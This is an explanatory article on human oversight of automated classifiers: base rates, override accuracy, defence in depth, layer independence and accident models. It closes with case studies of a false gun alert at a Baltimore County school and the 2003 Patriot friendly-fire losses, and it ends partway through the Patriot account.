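# Human Override of Automated Classifiers and Whether Safety Layers Fail Independently

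## How a classifier comes between a rule and a person

An automated classifier sorts cases into categories, such as dangerous and safe, by applying a fixed rule or a pattern learned from data. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out scans that may show a tumour, and banks use them to pick out payments that may be fraudulent. In many such settings, the classifier raises a flag and a person makes the final decision about what to do. A flag is any output that marks a case as needing action or attention, such as an alarm, an alert or a block. When the person does something other than what the output indicates, the decision is an override.

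Organisations often have a person oversee an automated system because they expect that person to catch its mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS warns in the same document that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. Much depends on where in the process the person is involved.

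A classifier flags possible violations of a rule, and a person decides whether to act on them. Queensland, Australia, uses road cameras this way to enforce its traffic law on mobile phones and seatbelts. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and image-recognition software picks out the photographs that look like an offence. A reviewer at the company that runs the system checks each of those and refers the likely offences to the state revenue office, where two people decide whether to issue a fine.

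The software looks for a visual pattern that tends to go with a phone in the driver's hand. It does not apply the law, so a person still has to judge whether the picture shows an offence. The EDPS points out that a reviewer may need little time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving, but more to decide whether the driver is breaking a rule.

The software also determines what the reviewers see. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office, 2025) reports that in 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million, a little over 1%, to the company's reviewers. The reviewers sent about 137,000 on to the revenue office, which issued about 114,000 fines. Software also crops the photographs before they reach the company, to protect people's privacy.

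### Four places for the person

In Queensland, no driver pays a fine until people have confirmed the software's flag. This protects drivers from mistaken flags, but it doesn't catch offences the software missed.

Postal sorting works differently, because there the person handles only the uncertain cases. The US Postal Service's machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed in the 1990s, and now read about 99% (USPS, 2024). Staff at a centre in Salt Lake City, the last of 55 still open, decipher addresses the machines can't read. However, this arrangement doesn't catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence. If it reads a badly written 7 as a 1 and doesn't flag the address as uncertain, the letter goes to the wrong house and no clerk sees the envelope. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among the common false assumptions about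 oversight, because a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers gave it no way to pass the case to a person.

A household burglar alarm lets its owner veto an automatic action. When a sensor detects movement, a countdown begins, and the siren sounds unless somebody enters a code. With the Queensland traffic cameras, by contrast, a driver is let off if the reviewer does nothing. Inattention therefore produces opposite errors in the two systems, because their designers chose different defaults.

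In other arrangements, such as driver assistance, the person may, and sometimes must, act even when the system has flagged nothing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that at the lower levels of vehicle automation the human is driving the whole time, even with both feet off the pedals. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the only remaining protection was for the driver to look up and brake. A driver can catch a hazard that the system misses only by watching the road as well as the dashboard.

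Real systems often mix these. For example, a radiologist reading a scan marked by software confirms or dismisses the marks, and may also find a tumour the software missed.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier can err by letting a dangerous case through (a miss) or by flagging a harmless one (a false alarm). Many classifiers score each case and flag those whose score passes a threshold. People choose the threshold, and with it the mix of misses and false alarms.

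PublicTechnology's *Major supermarkets trial age estimation tech government backed pilots* (2022) describes a trial in British shops of a face scanner that flashed green if it estimated a customer to be clearly over 25. Otherwise it flashed red, which meant staff had to check the customer's identity document. The age limit for alcohol sales is 18, according to the UK government's consultation results, *Alcohol licensing* (2024), so the scanner's threshold includes a seven-year safety margin. A 17-year-old whom the scanner takes for 22 still gets a red light, but so does a 22-year-old whose age it estimates correctly, who then has to show identification. If the shop lowered the threshold to 18, most 22-year-olds would get a green light, and so would that 17-year-old.

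Lowering a threshold means flagging cases on less suspicion (in the shop, this means moving the age line up). This reduces misses but adds false alarms, because the scores of dangerous and harmless cases overlap, and a threshold low enough to catch more dangerous cases also flags the harmless ones with the same scores. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier that separates the two sets of scores better.

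The number of false alarms a threshold produces depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 cases, 10 of them dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous cases and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

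The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value. Here it is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous cases that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags, then

positive predictive value = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.001, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, the formula gives 0.083. Eleven in twelve flags are false because dangerous cases are rare. If half of the 10,000 cases had been dangerous, the same classifier would have raised 4,500 correct flags and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 99%.

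Medical screening has the same structure. Matthews (2025) considers 1,000 women, 5 of whom have breast cancer, and a test that detects 85% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. The test finds about 4 of the cancers and raises about 100 false alarms. Statisticians call the share of real cases in the population the base rate. Calculating a test's positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct, requires the base rate as well as the test's error rates. OnlineStatBook's *Base Rates* describes a test that detects 99% of people with a disease and clears 91% of those without it. A positive result from this test is correct more than 90% of the time if half the people tested are ill, but less than 20% of the time if 2% are.

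Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier catches dangerous cases. The classifier in the table sorts about 99% of the 10,000 cases correctly. One that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate but miss all ten dangerous cases.

A low positive predictive value can also be acceptable. Suppose the operators lower the threshold until the classifier catches all 10 dangerous cases, and it now flags 3% of the harmless ones. Reviewers face about 300 false alarms instead of 100, and the positive predictive value drops to about 3%. Whether catching one more dangerous case justifies 200 extra checks depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a miss does. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, most fire alarms are false, and people tolerate them because leaving a building is a small inconvenience. The same article cites a rough estimate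 by the security writer Bruce Schneier that a system for detecting terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat. Each of those false alarms would take up an agent's attention and intrude on an innocent person.

Queensland has accepted many false alarms from the software. The company's reviewers pass on only about 5% of what it flags. The Queensland Audit Office presents the large volume of reviews as an advantage, since it lets people check more of the software's assessments while the software's accuracy improves. But the 5% figure covers only flagged assessments, so nobody can use it to work out how many offences are among the 205.7 million assessments that the software filtered out.

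The table shows the same gap. One of the ten dangerous cases is among the 9,891 that the classifier did not flag. If the reviewer's job is to confirm flags, even a skilled and careful reviewer never sees that case, so the classifier and reviewer together can catch at most nine of the ten. The reviewer can remove false alarms, and can add misses by dismissing correct flags, but cannot reduce the classifier's own misses.

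### Accepting and overriding

A person can override a classifier by dismissing a flag or by acting on a case it did not flag. Accepting its output likewise means either acting on a flag or leaving an unflagged case alone. Because the output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or overrides it, every decision falls into one of four classes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out these classes for any setting where a person can follow or reject a machine's recommendation. The 10,000 cases divide among them as follows.

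| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Right acceptance: acting on one of the 9 correct flags, or leaving a harmless unflagged case alone | Wrong acceptance: acting on one of the 100 false alarms, or leaving the missed case alone |
| The person overrides it | Wrong override: dismissing one of the 9 correct flags, or acting on a harmless unflagged case | Right override: dismissing one of the 100 false alarms, or acting on the missed case |

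Final accuracy is the sum of correct acceptances and correct overrides. An organisation wants the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly, which is the definition of appropriate reliance that the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts.

The override rate, the share of outputs that people reject, is easy to count, but it doesn't measure that ability because it counts right and wrong overrides alike. A reviewer who dismisses only the 100 false alarms among the 109 flags makes no mistakes and has an override rate of 92%. A reviewer who dismisses 100 flags at random has the same rate but, on average, dismisses about eight of the nine dangerous cases.

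Schoeffer and colleagues show how much final accuracy can depend on which recommendations a person overrides. In their example, a system makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person overrides three. If all three overrides fall on incorrect recommendations, final accuracy is 100%. If two do, it is 80%, if one does, it is 60%, and if none do, it is 40%, well below the 70% the system would have reached alone. A person who picks the three at random can expect 58%.

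An experiment with real people landed in the lower half of that range. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, with 20.8 percentage points coming from overrides of correct advice and 9.7 from overrides of wrong advice. Their final accuracy was about 64%, eleven points lower than if they had accepted all the advice. They had some ability to tell wrong advice from correct, rejecting 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, but the difference was too small to make up for the correct advice they rejected. The researchers excluded professional car dealers, so the figures can't be used to estimate how trained staff would perform when judging a rare danger.

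Final accuracy can also mislead. Some participants saw the system's separate verdicts from the car's photographs and from its specifications, alongside its overall advice. They followed correct advice more often than the other participants (75% against 70%) but overrode wrong advice less often (36% against 42%). Their overall accuracy was about two points higher, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Judged by accuracy alone, the extra verdicts look harmless or mildly helpful, but they made the display worse for a person whose job is to catch the system's errors.

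A low override rate is as hard to interpret as a high one. It may mean the classifier is good, nobody is checking, or staff are not free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had formal authority to change the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade such changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A count of overrides in those offices would have reflected the managers' caution at least as much as the advisers' judgement.

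Acceptance is also ambiguous, since a person may agree with an output because it influenced them or because they reached the same view unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates the two by recording the person's first judgement before showing the advice, and counts reliance only where the two conflict. Over-reliance then means having the right answer, seeing wrong advice and switching to it. This method is cleaner, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real jobs include no unaided first decision, and that asking for one may lead people to stick to it.

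Two questions about these arrangements remain. The first is why people accept a wrong output instead of checking for themselves (automation bias), or dismiss a correct flag after a long run of needless ones (alarm fatigue). The second is whether people's failures coincide with the classifier's. Defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that no single failure leads to harm, relies on the person to catch what the classifier misses. Even if someone reviews all 10,000 cases, the review adds much less protection than its own success rate suggests if a tired reviewer tends to miss the same cases as the classifier.

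## What defence in depth requires of a layer

Nuclear engineers introduced defence in depth in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). They placed several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the fuel, the cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. Because an accident can damage the barriers, engineers added levels of equipment, procedures and trained staff to protect them, with each level taking over if the one before it fails.

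The standard account of defence in depth is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually known as INSAG-10, which the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG-10 describes five levels of defence.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
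| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Built-in safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra measures, accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

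The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five.

Defence in depth is meant to keep a failure at one level, whether of equipment or of a person, from spreading to the levels behind it. The IAEA's advisers call the independence of the levels a key element in achieving this. Fires and earthquakes threaten that independence because they can cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. For a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor vessel, engineers may be unable to build independent levels. They then rely on precautions such as careful choice of materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

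### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason extended the idea from reactors to organisations in general. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his model to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, an air-safety official in Australia, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese. Reason published the now familiar picture in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

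In the Swiss cheese model, each slice stands for a safeguard and each hole for a weakness in it. A hazard causes harm when the holes in all the slices line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The safeguards against this include a convention for identifying left and right on scans, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a final check in the operating room. The holes can be active errors, such as skipping that check, or latent conditions left by earlier decisions about design, staffing or training.

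INSAG-10 sets out what engineers should build, whereas Reason's model explains how accidents happen despite safeguards that looked adequate. The model's main claim is that serious accidents usually result from several weaknesses together, many of them created far from the scene, so an investigation should not stop at the last person who made a mistake. Reason said no decisive experiment could refute the model and he never intended it to be scientific in that sense.

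The Swiss cheese picture leaves out much of what an organisation needs to know about its safeguards. It shows holes but not what caused them. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that Reason's 1997 diagram included workplace causes, which the 2000 version dropped. Without them, a reader can't see that a single cut in staffing might open holes in several slices. The picture is also static. Reason once added a mouse nibbling at a slice, but Safeguard's *Pure Reason* argues that the metaphor still could not capture the gradual erosion of defences. The picture also gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether the holes line up more often than chance would predict.

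Even specialists disagree about what the Swiss cheese model means. Perneger surveyed 85 people, mostly in health-care quality and policy, who considered themselves familiar with it. When asked how to make care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. Only 31% recognised that an active error is one of the holes. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

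### Multiplying miss rates

The numerical case for a second layer is that miss rates multiply. If two layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases, it seems that only 10% of 10%, or 1%, will get past both. This is correct only if their misses are independent. In general,

joint miss rate = first layer's miss rate × second layer's miss rate on the cases that the first has missed.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous cases and each of two layers misses 100 of them. If the layers fail independently, the second misses 10 of the 100 that got past the first, so the joint miss rate, the share of cases that both layers miss, is 1%. But those 100 may be hard cases for both layers. If the second layer misses 40 of them, the joint miss rate is 4%. If it misses all 100, the rate is 10% and the second layer adds no protection. The rate can also fall below 1% if the second layer is better at catching the cases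 the first misses than at catching the rest. Each layer's own miss rate is 10% in all these examples, so measuring the layers separately doesn't determine the joint rate.

Independence also makes a safety claim easier to check. The IAEA's advisers note that with several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from past experience. Suppose a plant wants no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Two independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands would achieve this, and 1,000 demands on each layer would produce about ten failures from which to estimate its rate. A single layer that met the target alone would need 100,000 demands to produce as many. However, engineers who rely on this method need good grounds for believing the layers are independent, and those are harder to find. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode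 Failures in Redundancy Systems*, had already found it generally difficult to assess how much failures with a shared cause reduce the reliability of duplicated safety systems.

In theory, several independent barriers should almost never fail together. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends Reason's model but doubts that bad luck explains many disasters. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, often for a small number of organisational reasons. An organisation that multiplies the miss rates in its design documents may therefore be counting layers it no longer has.

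### Redundancy, separation, diversity and independence

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. It protects against a random fault in one of them, but not against an event that destroys them all. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner with three hydraulic lines. An accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three, and the crew lost all hydraulics.

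Separation means placing components so that one local event can't reach them all. For instance, nuclear plants put duplicate safety systems in different fire zones. Separation would not protect against a design fault the systems shared, because the fault would be present in every zone.

Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. A tank might have a float and a radar gauge to measure its level, so that foam that disrupts the radar reading need not affect the float. Some countries have applied the same idea to people. The IAEA's advisers describe plants where a safety engineer works in parallel with the operating staff during abnormal events.

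Engineers hope to make safety layers independent, so that the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. A spring-loaded relief valve opens under the pressure in the vessel, so it works just as well when a power cut has disabled the electronic shutdown system. But if the same crew neglects the maintenance of both, the two become more likely to fail together. Equipment of different designs can also lose its independence, for example if one technician calibrates a tank's two gauges from the same wrong table.

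A person and a classifier can fail together when they rely on the same evidence, even though they are diverse layers. The reviewers of Queensland's traffic cameras see the same photographs as the software, so glare that hides a driver's hand could cause both to make a mistake.

### When an operator counts as a layer

Chemical companies use a formal method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which safeguards to count. An analyst estimates how often a triggering event will happen, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed. Suppose a stuck valve threatens to overfill a tank once every ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

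Because the method multiplies, a safeguard that does not deserve its place in the calculation can make a plant look ten or a hundred times safer than it is. Analysts therefore count only independent protection layers, which must meet four criteria. GE's *LOPA Workflow* attributes them to IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. In outline, a layer must be:

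- specific: designed to prevent or limit the particular hazardous event;
- independent: able to work whatever triggered the event and whichever other layers have failed;
- dependable: reliable enough to justify the failure probability in the calculation;
- auditable: open to tests and inspections that show it still works.

An alarm together with an operator's response can qualify as an independent protection layer, but the usual credit is small. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives a failure probability of 0.1, which reduces the estimated risk tenfold. Teaching slides from Purdue University add several conditions. The system must sound an alarm, not just display a reading. A trained person with a procedure to follow must always be at the alarm's location and have about 20 minutes before the hazard develops. Training is a condition for the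 credit and does not count as a separate layer.

The slides also tell analysts not to credit the operator more than once. If three alarms all call the same person, their failure probabilities can't be multiplied to get 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, because whatever keeps the operator from answering one may keep them from answering the others. The operator could be distracted, for example, since people who have to respond to alarms almost always have other tasks, according to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011).

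An operator who relies on the same sensor as the trip does not count as a second layer. If the sensor in the tank sticks at a normal reading while the tank fills, the trip does not activate and no alarm sounds. An operator who checks the display sees the same normal reading and, however skilled and alert, has no reason to act.

A shared sensor can make the trip and the operator fail together far more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. Suppose the trip fails 10 times in every 1,000 demands, 5 times because of the shared sensor and 5 times because of other faults. The operator misses all 5 sensor failures and, with a failure rate of one in ten, an average of 0.5 of the others. The two therefore fail together about 5.5 times in 1,000 demands, whereas multiplying their failure rates would predict about once. A separate sensor for the operator's alarm would remove most of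 the difference. This is why The Petro Solutions requires the alarm to share no transmitters, networks or other hardware with the cause of the event.

### A person who sees only flagged cases

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a reviewer who sees only the 9 correct flags and about 100 false alarms depends on the classifier much as the operator depends on the sensor. If the reviewer judges nine flags in ten correctly, the number of false alarms that lead to action drops from about 100 to about 10. But the reviewer also dismisses, on average, 0.9 of the 9 correct flags, so the classifier and reviewer together miss 1.9 of the ten dangerous cases, compared with 1 for the classifier alone.

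The arrangement therefore has two layers of protection against acting on a harmless case, because the classifier and the reviewer must both get it wrong. It has no second layer against missing a dangerous case, because an error by either is enough. If the classifier flags 90% of dangerous cases and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, the arrangement catches 81%. The protection against false alarms can still be useful. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) cites the ability to diagnose false alarms and prevent needless shutdowns as one benefit of having operators in chemical plants.

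Physical security has similar chains. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that a site's successive barriers are not independent layers, because they detect or delay an intruder and must be combined with a response. Adding a third fence gives guards more time to arrive, but it doesn't replace their response.

The reviewer would be a second layer against misses only if they also examined unflagged cases and a catch by either the classifier or the reviewer were enough to trigger action. If each independently missed 10% of dangerous cases, the pair would then miss an average of 0.1 of the ten dangerous cases instead of 1.9. The reviewer would have to examine 10,000 cases instead of 109, and there would be more false alarms because nobody could cancel a flag.

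Even if the reviewer sees every case, the classifier may add no protection when the reviewer also has the final word. Suppose a reviewer examines all 10,000 cases, ignores the flags and misses one dangerous case in ten. The result is one miss, the same as without the classifier. A flag helps only if it changes what the reviewer does, or if someone else has to agree before the reviewer can dismiss it.

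### Perrow: layers add complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and events follow one another too quickly for operators to work out what is happening. Extra safeguards can make such systems less safe, because each one adds parts and possible interactions.

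Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* recounts an example from the political scientist Scott Sagan of how an extra component can backfire. A second aircraft engine protects against the first one stopping, but any engine can also catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Suppose that on a given flight each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic fire, and that the aircraft can fly on one engine. With one engine, about 1,010 flights in a million end in disaster. With two, about 21 do. With three, the number rises to about 30, because the added risk of fire is greater than the reduction in the risk of all the engines stopping.

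Reason accepted part of Perrow's point. Larouzee and Le Coze list several hypotheses from a 1988 paper by Reason, including that more complex systems can contain more hidden weaknesses, and that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with better defences. The engine example fits both, since adding a second engine is a huge improvement and adding a third makes things slightly worse. The IAEA's advisers ask engineers to review every design change for harmful side effects, and they list reduced complexity among the ways to prevent accidents in future plants. These replies make a good case against Perrow's pessimism as a general rule, but whether a particular extra layer is worth adding still depends on the new failures it brings.

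### Sagan: people relax behind a backup

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) mainly criticized the rush to hire more guards for US nuclear sites after September 11, 2001. It warned that such efforts could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Besides failures with a common cause, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers, Sagan described two ways people respond to a backup. They may put in less effort because they expect someone else to do the job ("social shirking"), or take more risks because the system seems safer ("overcompensation").

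Norman suspects that shirking helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft in 2004. Someone had apparently installed switches upside down, and reviews by more than 100 people did not catch the error. The case is not conclusive, because diligent reviewers could also miss the fault if they all worked from the same misleading drawing.

Whether extra guards help depends on how much they cause each other to shirk. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, the force is 84% effective with two guards, 76% with four and useless with six. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that there was no public data on the size of the effect. When Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15%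 of its current value, the force peaked at about 92% with five guards and then declined slowly. With a 5% reduction, it rose to almost 100% and stayed there well beyond 15 guards.

Bunn also pointed out that adding guards can make them try harder. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a stronger force might persuade them to stay. Bunn proposed measuring the effect of force size with mock attacks. But guards know when a mock attack is taking place, so they may be least likely to shirk during one.

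Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Infiltrators made security decline as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make adding guards backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The decline depends on assuming that the site's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, so the simulation supports hiring more supervisors along with the guards more than it supports keeping the force small.

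The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who knows that a classifier is also checking. Suppose a reviewer who works alone misses 10% of dangerous cases, and the organisation adds a classifier that misses 30%. Both examine every case, and either can trigger action. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 3%. But if the reviewer relaxes and misses more than a third of the dangerous cases that the classifier misses, together they miss more than 10%, and the organisation would have done better without the classifier.

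The IAEA's advisers have rules against using backups to justify a weak or missing layer. Operators may not keep a plant running without one element of its defences just because others remain, and designers may not use accident management to excuse weaknesses at earlier levels. These rules can stop an organisation from formally relaxing a safeguard, but they have less influence on how carefully a person checks.

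### Leveson: control instead of barriers

The engineer Nancy Leveson explains accidents as failures of control. On this view, an organisation keeps a system safe by holding its behaviour within limits, and an accident can happen without any single part breaking. Suppose reviewers fall behind, and a manager raises the classifier's threshold to shorten the queue. The software correctly flags every case above the new threshold and the reviewers judge every flag correctly, but more dangerous cases now get through. An investigator looking for a broken barrier would not find one. An investigator using Leveson's approach would ask who may change the threshold and how that person would learn that misses had risen.

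Leveson also calls the Swiss cheese model a new version of the 1930s domino model, in which each event causes the next. She objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classifies both as chain-of-event models.

Hopkins replies that the two models have opposite logics, because the fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model an accident happens only if every barrier fails. He adds that Reason's fuller diagrams trace the holes back to management decisions, where an investigator would find the manager's new threshold. He sees nothing wrong with Leveson's own approach and considers it very similar to Reason's.

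This answers the comparison with dominoes better than it answers the objection about independence. Hopkins concedes that real barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse, which is how dominoes fall. He does not consider this a fault of the model.

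## Latent conditions and active errors

Hopkins's reply to Leveson relies on tracing a hole in a safeguard back to the decision that made it. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) supplied the terms for this. Active failures, or active errors, are mistakes and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually made by front-line staff such as pilots, train drivers and control-room operators. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until a local trigger exposes it. Most come from people far from the scene, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. Reason's book *Human Error*, from the same year, makes the same distinction.

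In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason preferred the term latent "conditions" because a decision can leave a weakness behind without being a mistake. His article *Human error* (2000), which made the Swiss cheese picture famous, describes two ways such conditions do harm. Some provoke errors at work, such as time pressure, understaffing and fatigue. Others are lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures.

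A trigger can be a human error, but the 1990 paper also includes technical faults and unusual circumstances, such as the cold on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. A classifier's false alarm is a nonhuman trigger, although the threshold that made it likely is a latent condition.

Reason supported the emphasis on latent failures with an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes, of which 52% were human performance problems and 33% were design deficiencies. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That figure matches a single subcategory, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems, or about 8% of all root causes. Lack of knowledge or training made up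 another 18% of the human performance problems. Counting these as oper
 errors too would roughly double the operators' share, so the result depends partly on who classifies the causes.

### Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating crisps outside the building with friends after football practice. Software from the company Omnilert scans the school's camera footage for objects resembling guns, and it flagged something in the student's hand.

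Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

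Under the school system's rules, only trained staff in its safety department validate or cancel an alert, and they call the police if they validate it. Other staff, including the principal, receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that 15 people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image, which on a phone could hide the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds.

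The inspector general also heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that investigators found weaknesses in school procedures that let staff pass cancelled alerts to the police as if they were still active.

The contributing factors sort as follows.

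| Factor | Kind | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| The software took the student's hand position and a reflective object for a gun | Local trigger | A technical false alarm |
| Omnilert's own reviewers forwarded the image | Active error, if it was an error | The company maintains that the system worked as designed by passing a possible threat to people for review |
| Staff without authority to validate an alert still received it | Latent condition | A choice about who gets notifications, made in advance |
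| A phone user could enlarge the image and miss the cancellation | Latent condition | A weakness in the display |
| Nobody could show who had received training | Latent condition | A gap in management and record-keeping |
| Procedures let a cancelled alert reach the police as a live one | Latent condition | A missing check between school and police |
| The principal reported the alert without noticing the cancellation | Active error | An immediate effect at the point of action |
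| The resource officer relayed the report | Active error, or correct procedure | The answer depends on whether the officer had a duty to check the alert's status |

The safety officials correctly overrode the classifier within two minutes, but armed police still came. The override changed the alert's status and sent out a notice. It did not remove the picture from anyone's phone, and nobody had to check the status before calling the police. By the time the report reached the first officer, it described a suspicious person rather than a software alert that three people had rejected. The precinct sent officers even though the police department had taken part in the cancellation.

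Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. The complaint, as summarised in *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the software's error, that the principal forwarded a screenshot without checking that the alert was still active, and that officers drew their guns, ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes an allegation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The school system's published rules contradict the literal wording of that allegation, but the inspector general's findings suggest that the rules did not work well in practice.

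The number of recipients matters because any one of them could restart the response to an alert that the safety office had cancelled. If each of 15 people independently has a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

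The students' lawyers propose that the police dispatch system log each cancellation automatically, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, and that nobody override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. These rules would have protected the students, but they could delay help if reviewers cancelled an alert about a real gun that the principal could see from a window. One way to reduce that risk is to make a cancellation binding for the original image but let staff report anything new they have seen themselves.

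### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In late March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had been misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters such as their own. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide. The track met all the criteria for an incoming missile, and they fired in self-defence.

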